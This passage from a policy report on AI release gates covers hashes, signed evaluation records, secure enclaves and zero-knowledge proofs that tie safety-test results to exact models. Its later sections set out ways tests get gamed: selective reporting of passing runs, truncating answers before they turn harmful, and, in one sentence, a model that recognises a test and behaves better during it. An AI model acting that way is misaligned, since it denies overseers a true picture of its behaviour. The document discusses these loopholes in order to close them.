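Rules for fine-tuned models could easily repeat these mistakes. California and China largely let developers decide which updates need a new check, so a missing test result may mean the developer broke the rule or decided it did not apply. Employers in New York depend on vendors for the data an auditor needs, much as a business that deploys a downloaded model depends on whoever trained it.

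Wright and colleagues would have the law apply according to what a tool does, regardless of how much weight an employer says it gives the result. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio and a single public collection of reports. An equivalent rule for AI might cover every change to the weights of a model that gives the public medical advice. It could also require developers who think they are exempt to file a short statement explaining why. Developers could still lie, but an inspector would have a statement to check.

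Publishing a bad test result carries legal risk, which needs its own remedy. One option is to bar the use of the result against a developer that reported the failure promptly and held the model back. That protection should end if the developer releases the model anyway. Otherwise, developers could run the test just to gain immunity.

### How to measure a gate for AI

The surgical studies relied on hospitals' existing records of deaths and complications. AI developers have no comparable records of the harm their models cause, and the largest companies release too few major models for a statistical comparison. Fine-tuning services are more promising for such a comparison because they handle so many models.

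A provider such as Microsoft could copy the Norwegian design by switching on a new safety check for one group of customers at a time, in random order. Independent testers would then examine a random sample of the models that customers deployed with and without the check, and would not be told which were which. They would have to use different questions from those in the check, because reusing the same questions would only repeat its results.

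This would not need an enormous sample. If 5% of deployed models are unsafe without the check and 2.5% with it, a standard calculation shows that a study with about 900 models in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would need more models if customers in the same group tended to build similar ones, and many more if the effect were as small as Ontario's may have been.

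The testers should also record how many customers with failed models fixed them, gave up, or left for another provider. These counts determine s in the net-benefit formula, the chance that a failed check stops or fixes a release. A check would protect nobody if it sent every unsafe model to a competitor, even though the provider's own figures would look excellent.

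## Records that prove which model was tested

A regulator or customer who relies on a safety test needs to know whether somebody tested this exact model, which test they ran, and whether the model passed. A product name is not enough to establish this, because companies change the model behind the name, and outsiders cannot check a bare verdict such as Microsoft's "deployable". Standard cryptography can tie a result to one model and one test, but it is harder to give outsiders a reason to believe the result.

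### Building the record

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A company can publish the hash of a secret model without revealing its weights.

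A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the software that splits text into tokens. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends hashing each file and listing the hashes in a manifest. A single hash of the manifest can then identify the whole model.

The evaluator also hashes the test, including the questions, scoring code, automatic judge and number of runs, because changing the judge alone can change whether the model passes. The system prompt and filters need a hash too.

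The evaluator then runs the test and signs the result and the time with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact text. Here is an invented record for a clinic's fine-tuned chatbot, with the hashes shortened:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | 7c1e…a94b |
| Base model | 03fd…52c8 |
| System prompt and filters | b6a0…17ee |
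| Test, judge and run settings | e18a…6d07 |
| Pass mark | At most 5% harmful answers and 5% wrong refusals |
| Result | 14 of 440 harmful (3.2%); 10 of 400 wrongly refused (2.5%); pass |
| Attempt | Second for this model |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:20 UTC |
| Signed by | The evaluator's key |

Before the clinic's computer loads the chatbot, it calculates the model's hash again. It continues only if it finds a record with the same hash, an approved test, a pass, and a valid signature from an evaluator the clinic trusts. Without a list of approved tests, a developer could write an easy test and sign a genuine pass. CoSAI recommends checking the signature immediately before use as well as after download, since someone might alter the files in between.

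If the evaluator later finds a fault in its automatic judge, it can look up and withdraw every record based on that judge's results. The clinic's computer therefore also has to check whether a record has been withdrawn.

Records like this would show any difference between the tested model and the released one. For example, Anthropic ran some weapons tests on an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1.

A developer running a model on its own machines can switch the check off. The check is more useful when somebody else, such as a hospital, a cloud provider or a model-sharing site, controls the machines.

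### Who signs models now

Companies already sign models, though mostly to show where the files came from. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), working with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software works with models of any format or size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A developer signs a model with one command, and a user verifies it with another (Sigstore, *Taming the Wild West of ML*). Sigstore is an open-source project that lets people sign with short-lived certificates, so there is no long-lived key for an attacker to steal and use to sign harmful files.

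Nvidia has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF has also added signing to Google's model-sharing site Kaggle.

The method comes from software supply chains, where companies keep signed records of which components went into a program and how they built it. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim about a model:

- an integrity claim, that the files have not changed since somebody signed them
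- a provenance claim, that a given process produced the model from given inputs
- a property claim, such as that the model got a certain score on a test.

A release gate needs the property claim, which is the least common kind of claim. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed four large AI providers and found that three offered services for reporting evaluation results, but none of the three signed the results. So a customer who downloads a signed model can usually confirm who published it but has no signed evidence that it passed a safety test.

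After fine-tuning, the downstream developer signs the new model and can link it to the base model's record. Readers of the safety cards that Chae and colleagues propose could then use that link to check which old results belonged to the base model.

### Why anyone should believe the result

A signature shows who made a claim, but a dishonest developer can sign a false one. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to signed receipts from AI providers because they come from the party suspected of cheating. CoSAI expects users to stop trusting a signer who lies, but users can do that only after someone discovers the lie.

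The simplest remedy is to have an outside evaluator run the test and sign the result. This is easy for an open-weight model, because the evaluator can download the files, hash them and test them on its own computers.

Proving which model was tested is much harder when the model's weights are secret. If the evaluator sends its questions through the company's ordinary interface, it cannot hash the weights, so it has to trust that the company has connected it to the right model. The company also sees the questions and might train on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of roughly half of 31 models. The evaluator could avoid both problems if it had the weights, but companies guard them closely. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected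 copy of a frontier model's weights to keep its questions secret.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave lets the company and the evaluator combine their secrets without revealing them to each other. The enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the cloud provider that owns the machine cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign an attestation, a report containing the hashes of the software running inside the enclave.

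Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a safety test around this:

1. The enclave starts and produces a signed report on its own software.
2. The company and the evaluator check that report against the software they expected.
3. The company sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions and scoring code.
4. The enclave hashes all of them, runs the test, and signs one statement containing the hashes and the score.
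5. It publishes the statement in a public log.

When a user later sends a question, another enclave loads the model, checks that its hash matches the one in the log, and returns a signed statement with the answer. The user can then confirm that the answer came from the tested model.

They tried this on Amazon's enclaves with Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, compressed to fit. The enclave had no graphics chip (GPU), so it produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Using ordinary processors instead of a GPU raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave then roughly doubled it.

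GPUs with built-in enclaves have since removed most of this overhead. Trask and colleagues, who work at Google and several testing organisations, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip, using questions from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The researchers estimated the computing overhead at below 5%, based on earlier figures from Nvidia. Legal agreements and reviewing each other's code took more effort than the computing.

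The evaluator, AVERI, still had to trust Google a good deal. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the enclave's report. Some of the code that ran the model also stayed secret. The plan was to let hidden code use only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave, but rewriting Gemini's software to fit this rule would have taken too much work. AVERI knew about this gap and accepted it, though a regulator investigating Google might reasonably refuse to.

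Enclaves also depend on the chip maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, and anyone with a manufacturer's leaked key could forge reports. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' chips, so that users can choose which report to believe. However, this makes the model and the questions less safe, because breaking any one enclave would expose both.

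### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. It then runs the model and produces a proof that weights matching the commitment produced a given answer to a given question. Anyone can check the proof, which does not reveal the weights.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this to whole evaluations by combining the proofs for all the test questions. It worked well for tiny models, taking 0.3 seconds per proof for a simple network that recognises handwritten digits. But a language model with only 250,000 weights needed 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) per token, and the file used to make the proofs took up 219 gigabytes.

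Proof systems have improved considerably since then. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, another system from 2024, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with about 400 billion weights. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip.

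Solberg's own system, Sable, proved the output of Qwen2.5-32B over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and an outsider could work out secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits open-weight models.

| Method | Model | Speed or cost | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator with a copy of the weights | Any it can run | Same as an ordinary test | The evaluator |
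| Enclave without a GPU (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion weights, compressed | 1.84 tokens per second; $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Amazon |
| Enclave with a GPU (Trask and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Less than 5% extra computing | Intel, Nvidia and Google |
| Zero-knowledge proof, 2024 (South and colleagues) | 250,000 weights | 46 minutes per token | The mathematics and its software |
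| Zero-knowledge proof, 2026 (FlashProve) | About 400 billion weights | About 111 tokens per second | The mathematics and its software |
| Proof that may reveal weights (Solberg) | 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens for 6.4 cents | The mathematics and its software |

A release gate needs to prove only a few hundred answers, once per version, so these costs matter less than they would for a chatbot that answers millions of questions. Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal system to process the same text. Suppose a test has 440 questions with 300-token answers, or 132,000 tokens in total. In the slow enclave without a GPU, the answers would cost about $7.70 and take 20 hours. With Sable, they would cost about $2 and take 50 minutes, if short answers cost the same per token as long ones. Both amounts are small compared with the price of a $5,000 test.

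The larger problem is that these proofs describe a slightly different model. Ordinary chips round numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve and Sable convert the model to whole numbers first. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Most of the differences may be harmless, and Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and maths. Nobody seems to have compared the safety of the converted models with that of the originals. A developer who proves that the whole-number version passed should therefore release that version or test the original separately.

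The proof also has to cover the whole answer. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token. An optional setting extends this to a full reply, but Solberg points out that a truncated reply still passes the check. In a safety test, a developer could cut off an answer just before it became harmful. Sable's proofs also cover the point at which the model stopped.

Song tries to avoid the conversion by checking random samples of the calculations in a provider's normal system. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. This check might deter a provider from secretly using a cheaper model, but it is far too loose for a safety test, because a single sentence can make an answer harmful.

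Somebody also has to judge the model's answers. In the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged them. An enclave can run an automatic judge alongside the model, while a zero-knowledge system would need another proof for the judge or would have to reveal the answers.

For most fine-tuned models, a signature from an independent evaluator is probably enough. Enclaves and proofs are worth the trouble when the weights are valuable and the two sides have good reason to distrust each other, as a government and a frontier laboratory might.

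### A valid record of a bad test

None of these methods improves the test itself. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". If a developer ran the standard benchmark from Egler and colleagues' study in a perfect enclave, most of the harmful models would still receive a valid, signed pass.

A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would also get a genuine pass. A proof can show that the model gave a certain answer, but not how it would have answered a real user.

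### Hidden failures

A record of one pass also reveals nothing about earlier failures. Suppose an unsafe model passes one run in five because its answers vary by chance. If the developer runs the test n times and publishes only a pass, the chance of having one to publish is:

**1 − 0.8ⁿ**

The chance is 20% with one attempt, 67% with five independent attempts, and 89% with ten. Every hash and signature on the published record would be genuine.

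Developers already select results in a similar way. Trask and colleagues cite a study which found that one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and then published the best score.

A public log of every test attempt would make failures harder to hide. The developer would have to enter the hashes of the model and the test before starting, and the evaluator would add the result afterwards. Each entry would include the hash of the previous one, so others could detect if a failure had been deleted. An attempt with no result by a set deadline would count as a failure.

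Model-signing logs, such as Sigstore's public log, record signatures for the models developers want to publish. Versions that failed testing never appear, so these logs do not prove which models were tested.

Once regulators can see all the attempts, they need a rule for combining the results. They could require exactly five runs and at least four passes. The unsafe model in the example would meet that standard only 0.7% of the time, while a good model that passes 95% of single runs would meet it about 98% of the time.

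A developer might retrain the model slightly after each failed test, which gives it a new hash and an apparently clean history. The log therefore has to group attempts by developer and base model. A long series of failures is a good reason for a human to look more closely, but it doesn't prove cheating, because a developer who repairs a model and tests it again will also produce one.

The other loophole is that a developer who has the questions can run the test a hundred times in private and submit only the attempt that is likely to pass. The evaluator can prevent this by keeping the questions secret and sending them only to an enclave that logs every run. This may be the best argument for using enclaves in a release gate, because a zero-knowledge proof of a test with public questions would not prevent private practice runs.

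Companies may object that a public log would reveal how many unreleased models they are testing. The public entries could contain only hashes and dates until release, while the regulator could see the names and scores from the start.

### When a harmless change breaks the match

A hash can show that two files differ but not whether the difference matters. Converting a model to another file format can change the hash without changing any weights. Compressing the model by storing each weight with fewer digits also changes the hash, as does merging it with another model. In each case the old record no longer matches, and a strict deployment system will reject the new file.

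Schnabl and colleagues tested the original Llama model and a compressed version. The original scored 58.9% on a test of general knowledge, and the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4%. The original gave toxic answers in 2.6% of cases and the compressed one in 2.4%. That gap is smaller than the variation between set-ups running the same compressed model, which ranged from 1.7% to 2.4%. So compression probably made this model less capable, but there was no clear change in toxicity. Another model, or a harsher compression, might give a different result.

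Regulators could require a new test for every new hash. This is the easiest rule to enforce, and an automated test costs little. But people often publish the same open-weight model in several formats and levels of compression, and repeating an expensive human review for each would be wasteful.

The alternative is to treat some modified models as equivalent to the original, so that they keep its pass. Schnabl and colleagues' system can help apply such a rule to compressed models. An enclave compresses the original model with published software and signs a statement containing the hashes of both models. Anyone can then confirm that the smaller model came from the tested one and wasn't fine-tuned along the way. The statement doesn't cover behaviour, so somebody still has to decide how differently the compressed model may behave.

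A sensible rule would depend on the change:

| Change | What happens to the old pass |
|---|---|
| New file format, with every weight identical | Stays valid after an automatic comparison of the weights |
| Compression with an approved method | Stays valid if the new version passes a short test |
| Fine-tuning | Ends; the new model needs its own test |
| Merging two models | Ends, even if both originals passed |

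The short test for compressed models could work like the change control plans for medical devices, with the regulator approving the method and the largest acceptable decline in advance. A merged model needs a full test because neither of the original evaluators has examined the combined weights.
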